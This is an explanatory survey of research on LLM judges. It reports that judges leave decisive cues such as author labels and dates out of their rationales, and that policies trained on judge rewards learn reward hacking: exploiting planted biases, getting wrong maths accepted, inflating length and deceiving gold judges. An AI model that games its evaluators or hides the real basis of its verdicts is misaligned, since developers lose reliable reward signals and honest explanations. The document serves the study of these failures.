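GPT-4o judged 100 pairs of factual answers. It chose the first answer in 62 pairs when the prompt attributed that answer to a human expert and the second to an unknown source. When the labels were swapped, it chose the first answer in 44. So in at least 18 pairs, GPT-4o chose whichever answer had the expert label.

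In each of those pairs, the label must have determined one of the two verdicts, because the answers stayed in the same order. If GPT-4o had mentioned the label every time the label determined a verdict, at least 18 of its 200 explanations would have included it. The CAR would then have been at least 9%, but it was zero.

The paper ranks the labels, from most to least preferred, as Expert, Human, LLM, Unknown. The evidence for putting Expert first is limited, because the expert label was tested only with GPT-4o, only on factual questions, and never against the human label. The other three labels came in the same order for both judges (GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash) and both types of text (factual answers and stories). The shift between LLM and Unknown was only 4 or 5 points in every case. The shift between Human and LLM was 4 to 6 points for factual answers, but for stories it was 16 points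 with GPT-4o and 22 with Gemini-2.5-Flash.

Dates often mattered more. When GPT-4o chose between factual answers, its choices shifted by 30 points towards the answer dated 2025 and away from the one dated 1950. Some of this preference may be reasonable, since an old answer can be out of date, but GPT-4o's explanations never mentioned the date either.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six judges and added cues about the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The CAR never exceeded 2% for source labels but varied more for the other cues, so the paper's title overstates the results for those cues. The table compares some of the actual rates with half the verdict shift, which is the lowest CAR possible if the judge mentioned the cue every time the cue decided a verdict.

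| Judge and cue | Texts | Verdict shift, in points | Lowest CAR if every decisive cue is mentioned | Actual CAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-3-Haiku, date | Stories | 71 | 35.5% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B, source | Stories | 45 | 22.5% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-235B, education | Stories | 74 | 37% | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B, source | Factual answers | 7 | 3.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3-235B, date | Factual answers | 32 | 16% | 57% |
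| Qwen3-235B, ethnicity | Factual answers | 3 | 1.5% | 46% |

In the first three rows, the explanations leave out a cue that decided many verdicts. In the fourth, the shift is too small for a CAR of 2% to mean much. In the last row, Qwen3-235B often mentioned ethnicity as a reason although it hardly affected the verdicts, so an explanation that mentions a cue is weak evidence that the cue mattered.

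These experiments provide little evidence about judges trained to reason. Five of the six judges in the second paper were ordinary chat models, and the sixth, Qwen3-235B, was the instruction-tuned version. The first paper used Gemini-2.5-Flash, which can reason before it answers, but the researchers read only a short explanation. The required output format also put the choice before the explanation, so the explanation could not have caused the choice.

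Evidence from other tasks suggests that longer reasoning may also leave out cues that influenced the answer. *The Silent Judge* describes an experiment in which Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models questions containing hints to the correct answer. The models often followed the hints but rarely mentioned them in their reasoning.

### What a reward for the verdict leaves open

A reasoning judge writes its rationale before the verdict, so the rationale can at least influence the choice. Training on verdicts does not require this. Let $\pi(r)$ be the probability that the judge writes rationale $r$, and $\pi(v^*\mid r)$ the probability that it then gives the correct verdict $v^*$. With the usual verdict reward of 1 or 0, the expected reward is

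$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \sum_r \pi(r)\,\pi(v^*\mid r) = \pi(v^*).$$

Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Judging the Justification* that two judges that are equally likely to choose correctly get the same expected reward, even if their rationales are completely different. One judge's rationale might be that draft B of the boiler email doesn't request a repair date, while the other's is only that draft A reads better. Training favours the more careful rationale only if it leads to more correct verdicts.

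A rationale can also determine the verdict without revealing a bias. Suppose a judge looks harder for faults in an email because it is labeled as a rival's. The judge lists real faults and bases its verdict on them. A developer would find nothing wrong with this rationale, although the judge might have missed the same faults in an email labeled as its own.

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how training on verdicts changes a judge's rationales. They divided human annotators' explanations into separate points and had a language model check how many of those points the judge's reasons matched, with each reason matching at most one point. They call the average share of matched points rationale consistency.

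In one example, a user wanted short advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini chose the same response as the annotators, who gave four reasons, including that the other response omitted the product's name and exceeded the limit. o3's explanation matched three of the four reasons, while o3-mini's matched none and instead credited the response for its emojis and for a heading that described the advertisements as under the limit.

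When Wang, Liu and colleagues trained a judge with GRPO, rewarding only correct verdicts, its rationale consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21, and from 0.24 to 0.17 on separate creative writing examples. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. A judge also trained on rationales earned nearly the same reward for correct verdicts, so the decline in rationale quality was not visible in that reward.

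### Scoring the rationale as well as the verdict

To prevent this, Wang, Liu and colleagues multiplied the verdict reward by a score for the rationale:

$$R = R_{\text{rationale}} \times R_{\text{verdict}}$$

A wrong verdict therefore earns nothing, and a correct one earns more if the judge lists the annotators' reasons near the top. Suppose annotators gave four reasons for preferring draft A, and the judge's first and third reasons match two of them. At the first match, all of the judge's reasons so far are correct, and at the second, two of three are. The rationale score is

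$$\frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{1}{1} + \frac{2}{3}\right) \approx 0.42.$$

If the matches came second and third, behind a general remark about tone, the score would be about 0.29.

With this reward, rationale consistency rose to 0.37. On creative writing it reached only 0.25, barely above the untrained judge, so most of the improvement was on the kind of data used in training. Judges were also more accurate than when trained on verdicts alone. The 14-billion-parameter judge scored 79.1% instead of 70.0% on JudgeBench, and 86.7% instead of 83.6% on RM-Bench. The verdict reward was still needed, because a judge rewarded only for its rationales began to give verdicts that contradicted them.

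This method needs human explanations for the training pairs. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes high-quality explanations as difficult and expensive to collect, and reports that imperfect supervision led to weaker judges and unstable training. *EnGRICH* (2026) uses explanations point by point. A verifier marks whether the judge's critique covers, contradicts or omits each point, and the judge revises its critique from these marks without seeing the correct verdict.

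Sun, Bai and colleagues instead score rationales without human explanations. Their method, DeCert, uses language models to assess three things:

- soundness, or whether the evidence and the conclusions drawn from it are valid;
- coverage, or whether the rationale addresses the important differences between the answers;
- decision support, or whether the verified reasons are enough to justify the verdict.

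The overall score is the cube root of the product of the three scores, so a high score on one cannot fully make up for a low score on another.

The decision support score assigns each criterion a fixed weight and counts a criterion that the rationale ignores as if it went against the verdict. If each criterion favours one answer outright or is a tie, the score is

$$S = \frac{1 + w_{\text{for}} - w_{\text{against}} - w_{\text{ignored}}}{2},$$

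where each $w$ is the total weight of the criteria in that group. For general requests, correctness and instruction following have weights of 0.30 each, completeness has 0.25 and clarity has 0.15. A rationale that prefers draft A only because it is clearer scores $(1 + 0.15 - 0.85)/2 = 0.15$. One that shows A to be better at following the instruction and more complete scores 0.55. This makes it harder to justify a verdict by style alone, though a judge could still describe a padded email as more complete.

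DeCert trains judges on pairs of judgments, making the better one more likely. A correct verdict always ranks above a wrong one. When every sampled verdict is correct, DeCert pairs the highest-scoring rationale with the lowest-scoring one, if their scores differ enough. ReflectRM instead treated the rationale that led to the correct verdict as the better one. DeCert can therefore train the judge on differences in rationale quality that verdict labels don't capture.

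DeCert judges built on eight-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen models scored 3.7 and 2.7 points higher, respectively, on RM-Bench than versions trained only on verdicts. To test whether the rationales depended on the answers' content, Sun, Bai and colleagues changed an important point in one answer from each of 1,000 pairs. The Llama judge's rationale reflected the change in 64.5% of cases before training and 88.9% afterwards. For the Qwen judge, the share rose from 87.2% to 93.4%.

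This is better evidence than a plausible explanation alone, because it shows that the rationales change when the text changes in relevant ways. It doesn't show that they include every influence on the verdict, and Sun, Bai and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established whether the rationales reflect how the judge decides. Neither they nor Wang, Liu and colleagues report a test with author labels. A judge could therefore learn to give better reasons and still score an email higher when told that it is the author.

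### Judging one rule at a time

Telling a judge to consider each criterion separately may not make its rationales more reliable. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) at Princeton tested six judges on 57 rules for AI behaviour. They compared each judge's verdict on the whole set of rules with its verdicts on the same rules in separate prompts. Requiring a verdict on every rule before the overall one made three judges more consistent and two less consistent.

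In one case, Claude Haiku 5.5 found that a reply recommending melatonin for a ten-year-old broke a rule against giving regulated advice, but found no violation when it judged the reply against all the rules together. Within a single response, a judge's verdicts on individual rules almost always agreed with its overall verdict, so a developer who read only that response would see no contradiction.

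Further training helped more. Liao and colleagues used GRPO to train Gemma-4-31B to make its overall verdict agree with its separate ones, and inconsistent cases fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. Greater consistency does not necessarily make the overall verdicts more accurate, because one violation is enough to fail the whole set. If each check independently had a 1% chance of falsely reporting a violation, 57 checks would produce at least one false alarm in 44% of cases, and the judge would learn to repeat the error in its overall verdict.

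## What happens when a model is trained on the judge's rewards

A fixed test measures a judge's errors on answers collected beforehand. During training, the judge scores answers written by the policy, which learns to produce more of the kinds that the judge overvalues.

Suppose a judge overvalues drafts of the boiler email that open with a compliment to the landlord, and 1% of the policy's drafts do so. In a test that scores a sample of these drafts, the flaw affects only 1% of the scores. Now suppose each training step raises the odds of a compliment by 5%. After $n$ steps the odds are

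$$\frac{1}{99} \times 1.05^{\,n},$$

so 57% of the drafts contain a compliment after 100 steps and over 99% after 200. Real training is less regular, but a rare flaw can become the policy's normal behaviour in the same way.

A flaw that the policy never produces earns no reward, so training can't make it more common. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) found in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* that a judge's accuracy on a fixed test poorly predicted which flaws a policy would exploit. The best predictor was how often the starting policy produced a flaw multiplied by how often the judge accepted it.

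### Planting a bias in the judge

With an ordinary judge, it is hard to tell whether a rising reward comes from better answers or from the judge's biases. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got round this by planting a bias of known size. They had Qwen3.5-27B score each answer against a rubric, and used the same model separately to check for one chosen feature. The policy's reward was

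$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b,$$

where $b$ is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 otherwise. The four features were particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a fixed layout. Reward hacking began, by their definition, when the biased reward pulled away from the clean one and the feature became common among the top-scoring answers.

Qwen3-4B was trained with each bias on two sets of tasks, one on following instructions and one on health. The model exploited six of the eight planted biases, starting between step 68 and step 478. On the instruction tasks, it began exploiting the favoured words at step 116, the layout at step 301 and self-praise at step 478.

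Wang, Hao and colleagues explain the order by how often each feature occurred in good answers early in training. They divided the odds of the feature among successful answers by its odds among unsuccessful ones, which gave 1.09 for the words, 0.86 for the layout and 0.53 for self-praise. As training makes good answers more common, the features they already contain become more common too, even before the policy benefits much from the bias. Six cases are few, but if the pattern holds, policies should find a bias towards length or headings early, because good answers are often long and well organised.

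The hacking also made the policies worse at following instructions. On a test of that skill, the policy trained on the clean reward scored 33.3, while those that exploited a planted bias scored between 23.7 and 27.3. But on Arena-Hard, a benchmark with an LLM judge, the self-praising policy from the same runs scored 10.5 and the clean one 8.5. The researchers suspect that the self-praising policy's learned habits also happened to suit that judge.

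### When acceptance rises and accuracy does not

In maths, a program can check whether a higher reward means better answers. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small Qwen2.5 policies on school maths problems, using only a judge's assessment as the reward. The judge saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. It wrote no reasoning, and the reward was calculated from its probabilities for "Yes" and "No". The table shows results for the 0.5-billion-parameter policy over 150 training steps, on problems outside the training set.

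| Judge | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

The solutions that fooled the judges were typically fluent. One had every step right until the end, where it added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

Wang also ran the same training with correctness as the reward. A policy with 1.5 billion parameters gained 5.4 points in accuracy, but the smaller one showed no clear gain, so the flat 33% in the last row may reflect the short training as much as the judge. The falls to 9% and 25% are harder to attribute to the short training, because the smaller policy ended at 32% when correctness was the reward.

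Judges that were better at separating right solutions from wrong ones before training tended to be fooled less by the policy here, with a rank correlation of −0.69 over twelve pairings of judge and policy. Even the best judge, though, ended up accepting about half of the wrong solutions in training. These judges also differed widely in ability, while developers usually have to choose among judges whose test scores are much closer together.

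### Training on judges that reason

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, a March 2026 study by researchers at Meta and Yale, makes the most important comparison for judges trained to reason. Its gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. The researchers had it score answers from 0 to 9, producing about 164,000 training examples, then fine-tuned Qwen3 models of different sizes to reproduce the scores.

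The non-reasoning judges learned to output only the score. The reasoning judges first learned by distillation, imitating the gold judge's written reasoning and scores. They were then trained by reinforcement learning with GRPO, earning a higher reward the closer their score was to the gold score. This second stage mainly fixed their formatting, reducing malformed outputs from 5–10% to under 1%.

Each judge then supplied the reward for training three policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, for up to 1,200 steps. The gold judge, which took no part in this training, graded the policies on 1,000 separate requests so the researchers could compare its scores with the training judge's.

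Most policies eventually earned close to the maximum of 9 from their training judge. When scored by the gold judge, every policy trained on a non-reasoning judge ended up reward hacking, whether the training judge had 1.7 billion parameters or 14 billion. With larger training judges, the gold judge's scores peaked higher and declined later, but they still declined. With the 14-billion-parameter judge, penalising the policy for drifting from its starting point did not prevent the hacking at any of the four strengths tested.

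The gold judge's scores kept rising for policies trained on reasoning judges with 4 or 8 billion parameters. They rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, which suggested to the researchers that the policies had discovered an effective strategy. Scores still fell for policies trained on a reasoning judge with 1.7 billion parameters, though less than for those trained on the non-reasoning judge of that size.

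### How little the fixed test foretold

Before training any policy, the researchers measured each judge's agreement with the gold judge on 738 examples. They used Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance. The table gives alpha multiplied by 100, so 100 is perfect agreement.

| Judge | Agreement | Policies under the gold judge |
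|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.72 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, distillation and GRPO | 89.34 | Kept gaining |
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.82 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, GRPO only | 85.99 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, distillation and GRPO | 85.94 | Kept gaining |
| 4B, reasoning, GRPO only | 85.10 | Reward hacking |

The 8B reasoning judge scored only 1.5 points higher in agreement than the 14B non-reasoning judge, but the policies trained on their rewards turned out very differently. Training on rewards from the judge with the highest agreement led to reward hacking. The 8B judge trained only with GRPO and the distilled 4B judge were just 0.05 points apart, but training on their rewards led to opposite results.

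The gold judge wrote the rubrics in the top row, one for each request. They raised an untrained 14B judge's agreement from 41.73 to 60.90, but the fine-tuned judge gained less than two points, and policies trained on its rewards still learned to exploit it.

The judges trained with GRPO alone are the most direct test of the claim that reasoning-trained judges are less biased. They wrote out their reasoning, and reinforcement learning rewarded them for agreeing with the gold judge. Yet they were no safer to use in policy training than judges that didn't reason. An ordinary Qwen3-4B with reasoning switched on did little better. It soon gave higher rewards to the policies trained on its rewards, but their gold scores improved only slightly.

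The length of the reasoning mattered too. The researchers had the gold judge reason at low, medium or high effort and distilled an 8B judge from each version.

| Effort | Average reasoning, in tokens | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 79.88 |
| Medium | 200 | 85.99 |
| High | 982 | 89.34 |

Policies trained on the low-effort judge showed the worst reward hacking of the three. Those trained on the medium-effort judge did better, but their gold scores were lower on average than those of policies trained on the high-effort judge.

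A smaller experiment with pairwise judges and Llama-3.1-8B as the policy showed the same contrast. The reasoning judge matched the gold judge's choice in 94.8% of test pairs, compared with 90.0% for the non-reasoning judge. Only the policy trained on the reasoning judge's rewards kept improving as rated by the gold judge.

### When the gold judge is wrong too

The researchers found that the high scores came from outputs that deceived the gold judge, so the rising scores were not evidence of better answers. Such outputs also deceived the judge of Arena-Hard-V2, a separate benchmark. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on unreliable reward signals, concludes that training with the reasoning judges had shifted the reward hacking to the gold judge.

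A gold judge misses any error that it shares with the training judge, so both scores can rise while the answers get worse. Distillation may well increase these shared errors, since it teaches the training judge to imitate the gold judge's reasoning, including its mistakes.

This allows another reading of the experiment without distillation. The researchers conclude that learning from the gold judge's reasoning makes a judge more effective. But the judges trained with GRPO only may have made more errors that the gold judge didn't share, so it could detect when policies exploited them. The distilled judges may have been just as easy to fool, but by answers that also fooled the gold judge. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the gold judge supplied both the training material and the final grades.

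The problem also appeared on another benchmark. Llama-3.1-8B, trained with rewards from the 4B reasoning judge, scored 89.6% on Arena-Hard-V2's creative writing tasks, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. The benchmark's judge was GPT-4.1, from the same company as the gold judge. Adjusting for style removed only part of the advantage. It lowered the creative writing score of the policy trained on pairwise judgments from 99.2% to 90.8%. The two Qwen policies scored lower on this benchmark, so the effect also depends on the policy.

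A panel of judges from different companies is less likely to share one judge's errors. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to check the training of Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions. The training judge was either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate gpt-oss-120b. At regular intervals, the researchers looked at the rubric criteria the training judge had newly credited to the policy and measured how many of these credits all three panel members rejected.

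| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, most of the apparent progress on medical questions late in training consisted of credits that the whole panel rejected. The more accurate judge reduced the problem considerably but didn't eliminate it. Mahmoud and colleagues found that both judges made the same kinds of mistakes, such as crediting a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part.

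The panel applied the same rubrics as the training judge, so it could not detect problems the rubrics didn't cover. *Checking the Checkers* reports that when strong judges compared answers without a rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts, even though training had used the more accurate judge. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant.

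Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no outside judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and a program compares how probable the policy finds those answers with and without the rubric:

$$\Delta = \ell_{\text{without}} - \ell_{\text{with}}$$

Here $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. As $\Delta$ rises towards zero, the policy's ordinary answers become more like those it would write if it could see the rubric. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, $\Delta$ stopped improving around the middle of training, at about the same time as the panel's scores, while the training judge's rewards kept rising almost to the end. A developer could use $\Delta$ to decide when to stop training, but like the panel's scores, it would not reflect anything the rubric leaves out.

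### Five judges with the same rubrics

Liu, Harrington and colleagues (October 2026) measured how much the choice of judge changes the trained policy when the rubrics stay the same. In *Judging the Judges: Confidence and Disagreement in Rubrics as Rewards*, they trained Qwen3-4B-Base on medical questions under five judges. (Soumik's study of formatting has the same main title but is unrelated.) The judges gave only a rating, with thinking off or set low, so the experiment does not test the effect of reasoning.

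The first two score columns are for the English part of HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics by physicians. GPT-4o-mini, which was also one of the training judges, originally graded the answers, and GLM-5.3-Flash, from a different model family, regraded the saved answers. The lengths are for answers to 1,000 of the prompts, cut off at 1,024 tokens.

| Training judge | Score from GPT-4o-mini | Score from GLM-5.3-Flash | Average length, in characters | Answers reaching the limit |
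|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.257 | – | 1,610 | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 | 0.285 | 3,016 | 16.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.309 | 0.290 | – | – |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.322 | – | 4,742 | 97.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 | 0.332 | 4,260 | 76.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.339 | 0.308 | 3,869 | 42.9% |

The final scores range from 0.296 to 0.339. This spread of 0.043 is slightly larger than the whole gain from training under the Gemini judge.

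GPT-4o-mini looked less successful as a training judge when another model, GLM-5.3-Flash, did the grading. The policy trained on GPT-4o-mini's rewards lost 3.1 points out of 100, compared with 0.7 for the policy trained on DeepSeek's rewards and 5.1 for an additional policy trained on GPT-4o's. The two GPT-trained policies may have learned to write in ways that GPT models overrate, which would be a form of self-preference or family preference acquired through training. GLM-5.3-Flash has its own biases, so its scores aren't a neutral reference either, but a developer who trained and graded only with GPT-4o-mini would have missed the difference.

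### Length growth and length penalties

Under all four judges with published lengths, the policy's answers grew to 1.9 to 2.9 times their original length. They grew most with gpt-oss-120b, which was the gold judge in the Meta and Yale study and the more accurate of the two training judges in the work by Mahmoud and colleagues. A judge that is accurate on individual criteria can therefore still lead a policy to write very long answers.

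Some of the growth may be justified, because a longer medical answer can meet more of a rubric's criteria. But the scores depend heavily on whether the grader sees the whole answer. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, the policy trained on gpt-oss-120b scored well above the untrained model. On the 1,000 prompts with the lower limit, it scored 0.208, below the untrained model's 0.266. Its answers evidently spread their useful content over much more text, which a benchmark with a generous limit does not penalize.

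Liu, Harrington and colleagues added a length penalty to the reward from GPT-4o-mini. The average answer shrank from 3,869 characters to 1,815, and the score on the 1,000 prompts rose from 0.296 to 0.314. The rise is within the margin of error, and the low limit favours short answers. Still, the result suggests that at least half of the text added nothing to the score under these conditions.

LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, also kept answers short, averaging 1,629 characters with a score of 0.295. The paper's text and table give different average lengths for this comparison, but answers are much shorter with LoRA in both.

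Neither method changes the judge's preference for length. The penalty offsets it by favoring shorter responses, and the developer has to choose how strong to make the penalty. If the penalty is too strong, a policy could get a higher reward by leaving out information that the user needs.

### Combining judges during training

Liu, Harrington and colleagues found that averaging several judges' ratings to dilute their individual biases did not help by itself. A policy trained on the average of Gemini's and DeepSeek's ratings scored 0.307, between the 0.296 and 0.338 of the policies trained on each judge alone.

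Ignoring answers on which the two judges strongly disagreed worked better. If their ratings differed by more than 30% of the scale's range, the program replaced the answer's reward with the average reward of the remaining answers in its group, so the answer had no effect on the policy. This removed about 5% of the answers and raised the score to 0.347.

The best version paired DeepSeek-V3.1 with GPT-4o-mini and also weighted each judge by its confidence. From the probabilities a judge assigns to the ratings 1 to 5, the program calculates an expected rating $E$ and a variance, and gives the judge the weight

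$$c = \frac{1}{1 + \text{variance}}.$$

Suppose one judge assigns a probability of 0.5 to a rating of 2 and 0.5 to a rating of 4. Its expected rating is 3, its variance is 1 and its weight is 0.5. If the other judge assigns a probability of 1 to a rating of 4, its weight is 1, and the combined rating is $(0.5 \times 3 + 1 \times 4)/1.5 \approx 3.67$. The policy scored 0.364 with both the weighted ratings and the filter. With the weighted ratings but no filter, it scored 0.330, lower than with either judge alone.

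Filtering may work because it stops the policy from exploiting one judge's leniency. In additional runs that paired GPT-4o-mini with a newer DeepSeek model, the filter removed about a quarter of the answers, and GPT-4o-mini had rated 99.6% of those higher than DeepSeek had. One removed answer contradicted an essential rubric item, but GPT-4o-mini rated it 4.99 out of 5, while DeepSeek rated it 1.96. If both judges overrate long answers, however, their ratings will agree and the filter won't remove that bias.

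The size of the benefit is uncertain. When GLM-5.3-Flash did the grading, the combined method still scored higher than the best single judge, 0.355 to 0.332. On GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions that needs no LLM grader, its lead of 41.2% to 40.6% was not statistically significant. The filter was also sensitive to its threshold. With Gemini and DeepSeek on the 1,000 prompts, a threshold of 30% raised the score from 0.314 to 0.330, but thresholds of 25% and 35% lowered it to 0.301 and 0.273. There is no obvious reason why only the middle value should help, so chance differences between training runs may explain part of the pattern.

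Another approach uses a second model, the critic, to argue against the policy's answer before the judge decides. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tests this on maths tasks, with Flash-Lite judging a policy comparable to the stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash. The policy quickly learned to exploit the judge when there was no critic. Adding the critic kept the judge reliable throughout training and raised the policy's peak accuracy. The critic needs limits too, because it can also learn to win by exploiting the judge's errors.

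## Training judges to ignore style and authorship

To train a judge against a specific bias, a developer needs pairs in which the biased choice earns less reward. If bold headings sway the judge, the developer could add them to the draft of the boiler email that leaves out the request for a repair date, then reward the judge for choosing the plain draft that includes it.

### Putting the attractive feature on the worse answer

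*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* sorts twelve biases into four groups:

- superficial quality, which covers length, cited authorities, formatting, assertive wording, flattery of the user, emotional tone and concrete detail;
- context, which covers claims about majority opinion and a phrase such as "wait, wait" between the answers;
- presentation, which covers position;
- diversity, which covers statements of the writer's gender or race.

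The list excludes plain mistakes. A judge that accepts 7 as the square root of 36 because it can't do the arithmetic has made an error, while one swayed by a confident tone is biased. The list also omits author labels and a judge's preference for its own answers.

To build a training pair for a style bias, the researchers keep the preferred answer of an ordinary pair and have GPT-4o write a new rejected answer that contains a subtle error and prominently displays the feature that the bias favors. GPT-4o then checks that the preferred answer is still better, which removes 11.9% of the new examples. Two human annotators examined 100 of the remaining examples and found that the preferred answer was still better in 96.

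The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, first learns to imitate GPT-4o's reasoning on 100 examples of each bias. GRPO training then gives the usual reward of 1 or 0 for the verdict and subtracts 0.5 for malformed output. The main version uses one bias pair for every four ordinary pairs.

The researchers measure the result with the Bias Sensitivity Rate (BSR), the share of correct verdicts that become wrong once the biasing feature is present:

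$$\text{BSR} = \frac{\text{verdicts right before the change and wrong after it}}{\text{verdicts right before the change}}$$

If a judge is right on 80 of 100 pairs and the feature flips 20 of those 80 verdicts, its BSR is 25%. A judge that guesses has a BSR of about 50%, so BSR also falls when verdicts simply become more consistent.

All figures in the table are percentages. On the four general benchmarks, a verdict counts only if the judge is right in both orders.

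| Training | Accuracy, feature absent | Accuracy, feature present | BSR | RewardBench | JudgeBench | RMB | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8 | 61.4 | 26.9 | 68.3 | 37.1 | 59.3 | 45.8 |
| Ordinary pairs only | 73.1 | 64.9 | 20.7 | 80.4 | 53.4 | 61.6 | 61.8 |
| With bias pairs | 72.1 | 77.4 | 10.8 | 79.7 | 49.7 | 60.7 | 59.3 |
| With bias pairs, no format penalty | 71.7 | 74.6 | 13.6 | 77.9 | 42.9 | 63.4 | 60.9 |

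Training on ordinary pairs lowered BSR by 6.2 points, and the bias pairs lowered it by another 9.9, so most of the reduction came from the bias pairs. They also lowered scores on the general benchmarks by between 0.7 and 3.7 points. Using more bias pairs did not help; with equal numbers of bias and ordinary pairs, BSR was 11.9% and the RMB score dropped to 53.2%.

Removing the format penalty raised BSR from 10.8% to 13.6%. The researchers suggest that without the penalty, the judge tends to skip its reasoning and go straight to a verdict. Yet the judge trained without it did better on RMB and RM-Bench, so the judge that best resists the listed biases does not score best on every benchmark. Each row comes from a single training run, and some of these differences may not replicate.

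Written reasoning reduced bias less than the training data did. A judge that began by learning verdicts alone ended with a BSR of 14.3%, compared with 14.1% for one that started from Gemini 2.0 Flash's rationales and 12.1% for one that started from DeepSeek-R1's. Training on the bias pairs also helped a scalar reward model built from the same Qwen model, which writes no text. With the loss unchanged, its BSR fell from 33.3% to 14.4% on the nine biases that apply to scalar models.

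The study's results for untrained judges only weakly support its conclusion that strong reasoning reduces bias. DeepSeek-R1 had a BSR of 11.8% and o4-mini 12.3%, but Kimi-K2-Instruct, which does not reason at length, had 12.4%.

### When a judge learns to distrust the feature

The judge trained on bias pairs was 5.3 points more accurate with the added features than without them, whereas a judge that ignored those features would be about equally accurate in both cases.

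Of every 1,000 test pairs, this judge gets 721 right without the feature and 774 with it. A BSR of 10.8% means that about 78 of the 721 correct verdicts become wrong when the feature is added, so the judge must also have corrected about 131 of its 279 mistakes, or nearly half. This makes sense if the judge had learned to treat the irrelevant feature as a sign of the worse answer, which it always was in the bias pairs for style.

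The altered pairs might instead be easier, since the researchers kept rewritten pairs only if Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the human label. But all 18 existing judges they tested became less accurate when the features appeared. Only the judges trained on bias pairs became more accurate, including the two scalar judges, which gained 5.0 and 6.5 points.

This is over-correction, and BSR cannot detect it for style because the test always puts the attractive style on the worse answer. A judge that rejected every draft with bold headings would have a perfect BSR of zero for formatting, but it would also reject the better boiler email whenever that email had the headings.

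The gender and race tests could expose the problem because they put the identity statement on the better answer, while the training examples put it on the worse one. But the overall BSR averages their results with those of the other tests, so it could hide a failure on the gender and race tests.

### Making a cue useless for earning reward

In *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) train small Qwen3 models on exam questions with two options and add an invented claim that most people favour one of them. That option is the right answer half the time.

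With a reward of 1 for each correct answer, a model that always follows the majority earns 50 on 100 such questions, as does one that always opposes it. A model that ignores the claim and answers 80% of the questions correctly earns 80. If the claim had always supported the wrong option, a model could have earned 100 by always opposing it, without any knowledge of the subject.

The full reward has two more parts, a small bonus for correct format and a term for independence.

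| Claim supports | Model chooses | Format | Accuracy | Independence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong option | Right option | 0.1 | 1 | +0.5 | 1.6 |
| Wrong option | Wrong option | 0.1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Right option | Right option | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Right option | Wrong option | 0.1 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.2 |

Always following the claim now gives an average reward of 0.35, always opposing it gives 0.70, and ignoring it with 80% accuracy gives 1.02. Solving the problem still gives the highest reward, but the cue is no longer quite neutral. If the model works through a question and assigns probability $p$ to the popular option being right, choosing that option has an expected reward of $1.5p - 0.4$, and choosing the other has $1.6 - 1.8p$. The popular option has the higher expected reward only when $p$ exceeds 0.61, so in close calls the model does better by going against the majority.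 Raising the last penalty from 0.3 to 1.0 would remove this bias.

The next table shows Qwen3-4B's accuracy before and after training, on subjects outside the training set. Wang and colleagues trained it only on majority claims. The gap is accuracy when the cue favours the right answer minus accuracy when it favours the wrong one. A model that ignored the cue would have a gap of zero.

| Cue | Favours right answer | Favours wrong answer | Gap, in points |
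|---|---|---|---|
| Majority claim | 83.8% → 91.9% | 70.1% → 83.3% | 13.7 → 8.6 |
| Expert or research claim | 82.5% → 87.9% | 73.1% → 75.6% | 9.4 → 12.3 |
| Irrelevant remark | 78.8% → 77.5% | 45.9% → 85.0% | 32.9 → −7.5 |
| Position (right answer first, or second) | 93.2% → 90.4% | 47.7% → 40.9% | 45.5 → 49.5 |

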